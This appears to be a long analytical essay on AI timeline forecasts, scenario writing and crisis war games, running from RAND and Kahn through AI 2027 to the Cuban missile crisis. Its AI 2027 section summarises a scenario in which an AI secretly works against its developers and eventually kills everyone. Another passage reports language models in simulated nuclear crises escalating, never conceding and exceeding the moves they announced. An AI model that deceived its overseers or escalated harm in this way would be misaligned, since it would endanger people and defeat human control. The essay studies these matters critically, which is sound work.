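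The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026 to a question about AGI. It asked whether, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists, and if so, when. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
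- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

The experts' median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, and their median estimate of the chance that it will is 80 percent. Together, these answers imply about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80 percent, and the chance reaches one half only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions. Readers who overlook the condition can easily conclude that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050, and this difference of seven or eight years comes entirely from how one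 reads the result.

### Moving the median

Grace and colleagues found a much larger gap. They asked some researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the forecast was an even chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the forecast was an even chance by 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the second date should not be 69 years later. Perhaps people picture a surgeon or a judge when they hear "occupation" and something smaller when they hear "task". Because the answers differ so much with the wording, either date is hard to interpret without the question.

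The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) misreported some answers from the panel's first survey. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what share of the panel would eventually say that each description fitted best. The report presented the answers as the probability of each kind of progress. But a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, and expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, will answer 25 percent for rapid progress even though she thinks it has no chance of happening. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the mistake.

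The choice of respondents also affects the forecast. In the 2026 survey, the institute asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

A panel's median forecast can also move because its membership changes, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose seven forecasters expect AGI in 2030, 2032, 2035, 2045, 2055, 2060 and 2070, so that the median is 2045. If newcomers who expect it in 2031 and 2033 replace the last two, the median falls to 2033. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), a forum post, therefore tracks individual forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for example, moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

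The institute again compared only people who had answered both times when it repeated a question about AI's likely importance by 2040. The question used a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the 264 moved by no more than a point. Gordon and Helmer had made a similar check on their war panel, because its membership changed between rounds. Among the people who answered both the first and last questionnaires, seven months apart, nobody raised their estimate of the chance of a major war within ten years, and the median member cut theirs by a fifth.

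### AI forecasts that have come due

Early forecasts about AI were mostly too optimistic. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation, quotes a 1957 talk in which the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He expected that within "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. The 1964 panel's forecast of a high-IQ machine for 1990 dates from the same period.

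Recent forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress. Participants in the 2022 tournament predicted how well AI would do by June 2025 on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. Experts assigned probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent to the scores AI achieved. The superforecasters underestimated progress even more. In another study by the institute, most biosecurity experts did not expect AI to pass a threshold relevant to human-caused epidemics until 2030, but it did so in early 2025.

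The superforecasters' result shows that forecasting credentials may not transfer between subjects. Superforecasters earned their title mainly by predicting political events. Their skill at this persists for years, which is one of the better-tested findings about forecasting, but it did not carry over to predicting the speed of AI progress.

Even the 2026 panel fell behind quickly. By the testing organization METR's measure, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success in late April took a human expert about 1.5 hours. The median expert on the panel expected that figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. By late 2026 the best AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though this is a looser standard than METR's 80 percent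 success rate.

These misses do not show that AGI will arrive before 2050. The panel's definition covers every occupation, and a system can do very well on tests but still fail at some part of an accountant's job. The forecasters of the 1960s may have made the opposite mistake by assuming that machines good at calculation would soon be good at everything else. Moving each new forecast earlier would correct for the latest error but might bring back the older one.

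Some forecasts predict what would follow from a particular result instead of when it will come. METR (2025) and the institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, if AI did well on various tests of its ability to do AI research. A government could use such answers to decide in advance which test results should worry it. It could also discard an answer whose condition was never met, whereas a forecast for 2050 can't be checked for most of the time that people rely on it.

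Forecasts of disaster are the hardest to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel estimates the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people. If that happens, it will be too late for anyone to benefit from learning which forecasters were good. In the same survey, the institute also asked about losses from cybercrime and about when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Those forecasts can be checked, and a forecaster who does badly on them gives readers a reason to put less weight on that forecaster's estimate of catastrophe.

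## Scenarios and crisis games, from Herman Kahn to AI 2027

An expert panel can estimate when AGI will arrive, but officials also need to think about what might happen before then and what they could do about it. For such questions, RAND's analysts wrote scenarios, which are detailed stories of how events might unfold, and ran crisis games, in which people play decision-makers facing an invented emergency. AI strategists now use both methods.

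### Kahn's imaginary wars

Herman Kahn did more than anyone to make scenarios popular. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he described a series of imaginary wars, from a World War III in 1951 to a World War VIII in 1973, each fought with the weapons of its year. Weapons were changing so fast that a sensible defense plan could be useless five years later. Kahn later defended scenarios as artificial case histories that could partly make up for the lack of real ones.

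Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener explained the scenario method in *The Year 2000* (1967). A scenario should show, step by step, how a situation might come about and what each participant could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. Kahn and Wiener extended long-term trends, such as economic growth and the accumulation of scientific knowledge, to get a "surprise-free" world. They then created variations that were more integrated, more inward-looking or more disorderly. They did not expect the surprise-free version to come true, because a third of a century without surprises was very unlikely.

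A scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely. A planner who follows an imaginary Berlin crisis hour by hour may notice that the two governments have no quick way to talk to each other. That problem is worth fixing whether or not the crisis happens.

The usual objection to scenarios is that vivid detail often makes an unlikely story feel probable, even though each added detail lowers its probability. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Even at 90 percent per step, the chance is only about 35 percent.

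The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations was that year. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although its scenario required both the invasion and the break in relations.

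The ending of a scenario can be much more likely than the scenario itself, because other paths may lead to the same ending. If war could come about in thirty different ways, each with a 1 percent chance and no two of which can happen together, the chance of war is 30 percent. A reader who dismisses the danger because one scenario is far-fetched is therefore making a mistake.

### Two Cold War games at RAND

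In the mid-1950s, RAND's mathematicians designed one game about the Cold War and its social scientists designed another. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a study based on RAND's archives, compares the two.

The mathematicians, including Alexander Mood and Olaf Helmer, wanted a game that could test strategies scientifically. Their players jointly managed nineteen countries with simple five-commodity economies. They could trade, form alliances, sabotage one another and go to war. A table fixed the damage from nuclear weapons. The victim of one type of hydrogen-bomb attack, for example, lost 60 percent of its capital and 40 percent of its population. Helmer wanted experts to use their judgment only in setting up the model. During play, he thought, a person acted as "something like an analogue computer."

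Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and their colleagues in the social science division thought this design was ridiculous because governments act on history, culture, psychology and emotion, which nobody could turn into reliable numbers. They also pointed out that human judgment was still in the game, hidden in the numbers the mathematicians chose.

The social scientists played their own version four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Teams of specialists acted as the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western European countries. They could make any move the referees found plausible, and they submitted their moves secretly to the referees, who could leak or distort some of the information. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controlled, such as famines and the deaths of leaders. For the last round, thirteen people from RAND and the State Department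 worked nearly full time for a month.

Players in the mathematicians' games used nuclear weapons several times. In one game, the two superpowers began by using hydrogen bombs, and a player representing the Middle East then occupied them both. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the social scientists' game. W. P. Davison, who worked on that game at RAND, recalled that people who had called for bold policies in their publications became as cautious as the officials they had criticized when they played.

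*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to realism, which made players feel responsible for what they did. This is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it because the two games also had different players, rules and lengths. The social scientists told the Soviet and European teams to do what they thought the real governments would do, and no real government had used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Some of the restraint may have come from those instructions.

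Later games provide better evidence. Davison took the social scientists' format to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Lincoln Bloomfield developed it further. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied 26 games from 1958 to 1972, many with diplomats, officers and nuclear strategists as players, and found that players used nuclear weapons in only two. They rarely called the weapons immoral and more often worried about retaliation, their reputation or whether the weapons would be of practical use.

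The social scientists also learned things they had not set out to test. In one round, the Soviet team pursued a "peaceful" foreign policy while modernizing its forces. The NATO teams then began to quarrel over strategy, and the Europeans were unwilling to spend heavily on weapons. A payoff table would have included this outcome only if its author had already thought of it.

### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

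The Pentagon soon began running political-military games. In April and September 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff held two, SIGMA I-64 and SIGMA II-64, to explore what might happen if the United States put growing military pressure on North Vietnam. The players in September included McGeorge Bundy, John McNaughton and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force.

H. R. McMaster, a soldier and historian, describes both games in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997). In the games, bombing did not make Hanoi give in. North Vietnam had little industry to lose, the insurgents needed few supplies from outside, and the team playing Hanoi responded by stepping up the war in the South. The American side then had to choose between a much larger war and a humiliating retreat. The real bombing campaign began five months after the second game and met much the same problems.

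Officials could discount the result because Americans had played Hanoi and American umpires had decided what the bombs achieved. Anyone who believed in bombing could say that the real North Vietnamese would behave differently. The games also showed a plan failing, but not which plan would succeed. LeMay could conclude that the bombing should be heavier, while George Ball, the under secretary of state, used the September game that autumn to argue against bombing. Most senior officials thought that losing South Vietnam would be worse than trying a doubtful plan.

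The games had raised the question of what the United States would do if Hanoi kept fighting, and officials could have settled it before the first raid. They did not need to treat the games as predictions to do so, and two games that came close to what happened do not prove that games can predict wars.

### How AI 2027 was made

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027*, is a sequel to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the earlier forecast was accurate enough that a reader in 2025 could have mistaken it for a slightly garbled history. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

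In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI to speed up its own research. They wrote the story one period at a time, drawing on trends, war games and comments from experts. When they reached the end, they discarded the draft and started again.

In the story, China steals one of OpenBrain's best models in early 2027, and AI takes over the company's programming soon afterward. By autumn an AI system is doing most of the research, and the staff find evidence that it is working against them. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using it. The story follows a single course until this decision, then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the system, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, they restrict the system and build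 safer ones whose reasoning people can follow. Humanity survives, but a small group holds enormous power.

Kahn and Wiener wanted a scenario to show the alternatives at every step. AI 2027 explores alternatives in detail at only one step and states a different aim, "predictive accuracy". That aim exposes it more directly to the criticism that vivid detail makes a scenario seem more likely than it is. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, accepts that each added detail makes a scenario less likely. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals that AI systems develop in the story.

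The title caused further confusion. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year could still have only a 15 percent chance, for example.

Critics also attacked the calculations behind the date. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of the models assumed that the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1). The curve therefore shoots upward within four years almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start, so the date depends mostly on this assumption, though readers might credit it to the data.

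### AI 2027 at the end of 2026

*AI 2027* included many numbers so that people could check it. In February 2026, two of its authors did so in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026), concluding that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario had one company leading its rivals by three to nine months, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put the actual lead at two months at most.

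The 65 percent figure comes from averaging within categories first, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. A simple average of all fifteen gives 75 percent. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that the score for AI's effect on research was low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point, not because growth had been slow. A separate project, *ai 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, gives each prediction its own page with evidence on both sides. Its creator has no connection to the authors but uses their grades as one point of reference.

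In late 2025, the AI 2027 authors expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By April 2026 they had moved their forecasts earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) changed Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.

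The largest revision came on November 10, 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of their story. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team in the world working without AI.

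Progress against the scenario's other claims for the end of 2026 has been mixed. According to the exchange on Second Thoughts, revenue has moved further ahead of the scenario since February. Programming ability seems to be behind. At the scenario's pace, AI would by now complete tasks that take a person about three working weeks, with 80 percent success. The best agents still seem well short of that. METR's figure in May was 3.1 hours, which would have had to double about every six weeks to reach three working weeks by now.

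In AI 2027, better programming speeds up research. If research is speeding up ahead of the scenario's schedule while programming lags behind it, either research speed depends less on programming than the scenario assumes or one of the measurements is wrong. METR would not have been surprised by any rate of progress from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 instead of 1.7.

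Other forecasters also brought their dates forward in November, and *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported on experts who thought superintelligence could come as soon as 2027. But *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes clear that many of them were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than as many independent estimates would be.

The AI Futures Project has moved closer to Kahn's idea of what a scenario is for. In July 2026 it released *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls "the least bad plan we currently know of". A plan can be worth reading even if nobody expects events to follow it and its dates turn out to be wrong.

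### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND has returned to crisis games with a series called Day After AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux, et al., 2025) describes the design. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, with no preparation, and usually play the president's senior national security advisers. They respond to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The crisis then changes, typically for the worse, and they respond again. Note-takers record what the players argue about and which plans or abilities they wish they had.

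Girven, who writes for RAND's team, reports that the team had run 52 sessions with nine scenarios by late 2025. The table shows three of those scenarios and a European series that uses the same method.

| Exercise | Sessions | Players | The crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10 to 16 per session | China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI in a year; an American company then says it has AGI and asks for government help |
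| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in total | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles; the attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 in total | A virus designed with AI escapes and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons |
| Germany, the Netherlands and France | 3 | 15 to 20 per session | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks; a rival model with public weights then appears |

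In Two Moonshots, players disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that those who feared falling behind wanted to speed up American AGI work or obstruct China's. Those more worried about AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The race models differ on the same question, which officials in the game had to settle in an afternoon.

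Players in Robot Insurgency could not agree on a response until they knew who was attacking. If China was behind the attack, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If a runaway AI was behind it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government could hardly do both, so players looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised.

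*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a crisis game in which players disagreed about whether AI only helps people who could already make biological weapons or enables others to make them. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people likely to misuse them. They gave the highest priority to better systems for detecting outbreaks, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

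In Europe, officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found a further difficulty that the American scenarios lacked, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. The government in the scenario had publicly funded the company whose model the criminals were using, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. The government also couldn't independently judge how dangerous the model was, so it had to rely on the company's word.

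These sessions are good at revealing missing plans, but a few of them cannot show what a real government would do. People in one room influence each other, so fifty players across four sessions are closer to four observations than to fifty. If a quarter of all such groups would recommend a military strike, there is still a 32 percent chance (0.75⁴) that none of four groups would, and a 6 percent chance that none of ten would.

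The choice of players also matters. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and only one of the four groups consisted entirely of current and former officials. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between sessions. Smith and colleagues say they would need many more runs of a scenario to identify trends. Girven describes the goal as preparation rather than prediction.

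### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Language models can play far more games than senior officials have time for. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

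On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended move and then chose its actual move. Both sides chose at the same time from thirty options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne adapted these options from the 44-step escalation ladder in Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965). To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one without telling the opponent.

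At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and at least one side threatened an all-out nuclear attack in 76 percent. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and GPT-5.2 reached it through the accident rule in the other two. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne included these accidents in the totals without saying so. The objection is fair for the count of all-out wars, but accidents are unlikely to explain nuclear use in 20 of 21 games.

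Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models, usually because it held back while its opponent advanced. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used nuclear weapons in every game. A safety test without time pressure could therefore have missed this behavior. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

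Payne sees support for Kahn in these results, because the side more willing to escalate usually gained an advantage. The rules of Payne's game make this almost inevitable. Each turn, the side that had chosen the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. The models had access to the results of earlier turns, so they could have learned that escalation won territory. The game shows that the models could follow Kahn's logic, but not that this logic holds in real crises.

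The models used their reputations much as Schelling would have advised. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time when little was at stake, but at higher levels of escalation it usually went further than it had said it would. The threats seldom worked, and being believed made a crisis safer only when the player was believed to be cautious. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Two copies of Claude, which had good reason to believe each other's threats, finished their game in seven turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for forty turns without using a nuclear weapon.

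Schelling's brinkmanship requires both sides to fear the disaster they are risking. A model that loses a fictional country may have nothing to fear, like the players in the mathematicians' game at RAND. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests another reason for the escalation. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which has much more about threats and resolve than about backing down or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it. Nobody has confirmed either explanation.

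Panda and Reddie think games played by language models provide evidence about the models and hardly any about people. Thousands of extra runs would not change that. They would rather have models do the slow work around human games, such as writing background material, answering players' questions and sorting hundreds of pages of notes. That would lower the cost of running a scenario with officials forty times instead of four.

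## The Cuban missile crisis and what rational-actor models leave out

In a crisis game, a team decides what its government will do, and the referees usually assume the government does it. In October 1962, President Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had to act through armies, navies and intelligence services with their own routines and quarrels. The Soviet Union had secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, where an American U-2 spy plane photographed them on October 14. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on October 22. Six days later, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

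The models of Schelling and Ellsberg treat each side in a crisis as a unitary rational actor, a state that decides as one mind with consistent aims. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and RAND consultant, explained the crisis in three ways, only one of which makes that assumption.

### Three explanations

Allison called the usual approach Model I. The analyst looks at what a state did and works out which goal would make the action sensible. In Model II, the action is the output of large organizations following their routines, so the analyst asks which organization produced it and what that organization was doing the day before. In Model III, the action results from bargaining among officials who want different things, and it may be something none of them wanted.

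Graham Allison compared analyzing foreign policy to watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the pieces. A viewer would assume that one player was moving them. But a loose alliance of departments could be moving them, each following standard procedures for its own pieces, or several players could be bargaining over every move.

Schelling was one of Allison's examples of Model I. Allison pointed out that Schelling's confidence in second-strike forces came from calculating what a rational opponent would do rather than from studying past cases. He thought the chance of a nuclear attack depended more on organizational facts, such as who can physically launch a missile and what troops do when they go on alert. He offered no measurements to support this, so it was only a rival hypothesis.

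### The missiles under the palm trees

The Soviets hid the missiles well during the voyage to Cuba but badly after they arrived. In June 1962, Viktor Yesin, a young lieutenant in the missile forces, was in a unit that got orders to pack for an exercise somewhere far away. He learned that he was going to Cuba more than a month later, on a freighter in the Atlantic. Once the missiles were ashore, though, they were visible to a camera fourteen miles up.

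A Model I analyst, who treats the state as a rational actor, has to find a purpose in the failure to hide the missiles. Khrushchev may have wanted Kennedy to see them, but he planned to reveal them himself in November, when they would be ready and Kennedy could do little about them, and early discovery ruined that plan. More plausibly, he may have valued speed over concealment because the secret had to last only a few more weeks. But that doesn't explain why the troops brought camouflage nets that did not work.

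The explanation in Yesin's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2013) fits Model II. A handful of General Staff officers, none of them a missile specialist, planned the operation and assumed that the standard camouflage nets would do. The nets matched Russia's conifer forests, but in Cuba the crews had to work among palms 10 to 20 meters apart. The crews arranged their equipment in the usual straight line, which CIA analysts recognized from photographs of missile units in the Soviet Union. They also faced an unrealistic deadline of November 1, torrential rain and a shortage of digging machinery. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, which introduces Soviet documents declassified in 2022, adds that fuses failed and equipment corroded in the tropical climate. Requests for new equipment went to Moscow from the spring onward, but Moscow did nothing until August.

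An analyst using Model III asks who told Khrushchev what. Sergei Biryuzov, who commanded the missile forces but knew little about missiles, visited Cuba and reported that the palms would hide them. In July another general, Igor Statsenko, flew over the sites and saw that the trees covered only a sixteenth of the ground. He and his colleagues told their superiors, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev, according to *Blundering on the brink*, by the historians Radchenko and Zubok. One guess is that Biryuzov was reluctant to contradict his own advice.

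If Khrushchev believed that palm trees would hide the missiles, sending them was less foolish than it looks. A rational-choice model that allows for bad information can therefore explain his decision, but not why his information was bad. Secrecy was part of the reason, because the planners could not consult specialists without revealing the plan to more people.

### Delay in Washington

The American government was also divided. A CIA agent in Cuba saw the rear of a missile on September 12. His report reached headquarters on September 21, two days after the heads of American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets would not put such missiles in Cuba. On October 4 a committee ordered a U-2 flight over western Cuba, but the successful flight took place ten days later. During those ten days, the State Department pressed for a less risky option, while the Air Force and the CIA argued over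 who should fly. A pilot in uniform would cause less trouble if the Soviets shot him down, but the CIA's aircraft were better at avoiding Soviet missiles. In the end, Air Force pilots learned to fly the CIA's planes.

Organizations also shaped Kennedy's choices. Most of his advisers at first preferred a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force already had plans for dealing with Castro, and it produced one for bombing missile sites, storage depots, airports and even the artillery near the American base at Guantanamo. Its tactical commander would not guarantee that a surgical strike would be more than 90 percent effective. Allison thought this estimate was wrong, but it helped rule out the strike. By October 3, before anyone had photographed a missile, the Navy had begun moving ships into position for a possible blockade.

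### Corrections to Allison

Allison expanded his paper into a book, *Essence of Decision* (1971), which became a standard text. In it he suggested that the Soviet crews left the sites in Cuba uncovered because they never hid such sites at home. By Yesin's account, the crews had nets and used them out of habit, which contradicts that detail but supports Allison's idea that they were following routine.

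A more famous error remained in the 1999 revised edition, which Allison wrote with Philip Zelikow. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, points out that the book repeated the claim that Soviet ships carrying missiles turned back at the last moment, when they met American warships. The journalist Michael Dobbs replotted the ships' positions from naval intelligence logs and found that they had reversed course the day before, according to Beam's *Facts are a Casualty of Missile Crisis*. Khrushchev had therefore already avoided a clash at sea by the time Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that "the other fellow just blinked". This makes Khrushchev look more careful and makes the contest of nerve between the leaders a smaller part of the danger.

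Other critics attacked the models. Bendor and Hammond (1992) argued in *Rethinking Allison's Models* that Model I is too simple because it assumes the state has complete information, although uncertainty about the enemy is central to international politics. They also thought that several propositions in Model II were logically mistaken and that Models II and III overlapped. For example, Allison used the quarrel over the U-2 to illustrate organizational routine, but it would illustrate bargaining just as well. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the 1999 edition neither explained the crisis nor fixed all the conceptual problems of the first.

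These criticisms count against Allison's claim to have three separate theories, but his more modest point still holds. Bendor and Hammond themselves stress that even perfectly rational officials with the same goals can fail when each has only some of the information and nobody has settled who should share it with whom.

### October 27

Dobbs argues that the real danger came from events that neither leader fully controlled, several of which happened on Saturday, October 27. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot without permission from Moscow. Another U-2, on a routine flight from Alaska to collect air samples near the North Pole, strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off to escort it home. The American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, which their base had loaded when the alert level rose. The flight is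 undisputed, and Khrushchev complained about it to Kennedy the next day, writing that his forces could have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

That evening American ships and aircraft forced a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. According to records published by the National Security Archive, Kennedy had at first forbidden attacks with depth charges, but after talking to his defense secretary he allowed small practice charges as a signal. The Americans did not know that B-59 carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead.

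According to evidence collected by the National Security Archive (2022), searchlights blinded the captain, Valentin Savitsky, when he climbed onto the conning tower, and aircraft were firing their cannon close to the boat. He thought that war had begun, ordered an emergency dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, another officer who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Popular accounts often tell a tidier story, in which three officers voted on whether to fire the torpedo and one of them, Arkhipov, saved the world.

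In his only known public statement, from 1997, Arkhipov confirmed the confusion on the tower but avoided the subject of a nuclear launch and did not mention his own part. The men who reported the order for the torpedo did not witness the exchange, and one of them commanded a different submarine. The Russian files on the operation were still closed in 2022. There is therefore good evidence that Savitsky panicked, and he probably gave the order, but nobody can say how close he came to firing.

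The United States also launched rockets during the crisis. On October 26 the Air Force carried out a scheduled test of a long-range missile at Vandenberg in California, where crews had been putting nuclear warheads on other missiles. Officials had postponed a launch from Cape Canaveral planned for October 24 because the rocket would head toward the Soviet Union at a sensitive time, but the National Security Archive found that it went up on October 27. Nobody has shown that the Soviets mistook either launch for an attack.

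### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used such events to test two theories. The first was the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which holds that some systems are so complex that small failures combine in unforeseen ways, and so tightly connected that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. In Perrow's view, safeguards reduce such accidents but cannot eliminate them. The second theory came from researchers who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and found that well-run organizations could handle dangerous technology with very few serious failures.

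| | High reliability | Normal accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety as a goal | Leaders can put it first | It competes with output, budgets and careers |
| Backup systems | They make up for parts that fail | They add complexity and can hide or cause failures |
| Training and local discretion | Well-drilled staff respond correctly on the spot | Nobody can train for failures that nobody foresaw |
| Learning | Organizations learn from mistakes | Fear of blame distorts the reports they learn from |

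Sagan found many more close calls with American nuclear weapons than their safety record suggested. There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, and the armed forces had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, so the weapons looked like an easy case for the reliability theory. On the night of October 25, 1962, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear he mistook for an intruder climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring sounded the signal for war instead, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear missiles. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

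Backup systems sometimes added to the danger. In 1968 a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. The Air Force kept bombers in that area partly to check on the warning radar at Thule if headquarters lost contact with it. If the bomber had hit the base, headquarters could have lost the radar and its backup at once, which would have looked like the start of an attack.

Shared causes of this kind undermine the usual argument for redundancy. If two safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, independently of each other, they fail together once in ten thousand times. But if a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in a thousand times.

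Sagan concluded that the evidence favored Perrow. A reliability theorist can object that no accident led to nuclear war, and can count it as a success that people such as Arkhipov and the officer at Volk Field caught the errors. Todd La Porte, one of the researchers whose work Sagan had tested, also complained that Sagan had attacked a straw man. La Porte said that he and his colleagues had described some unusual organizations and had never promised freedom from accidents.

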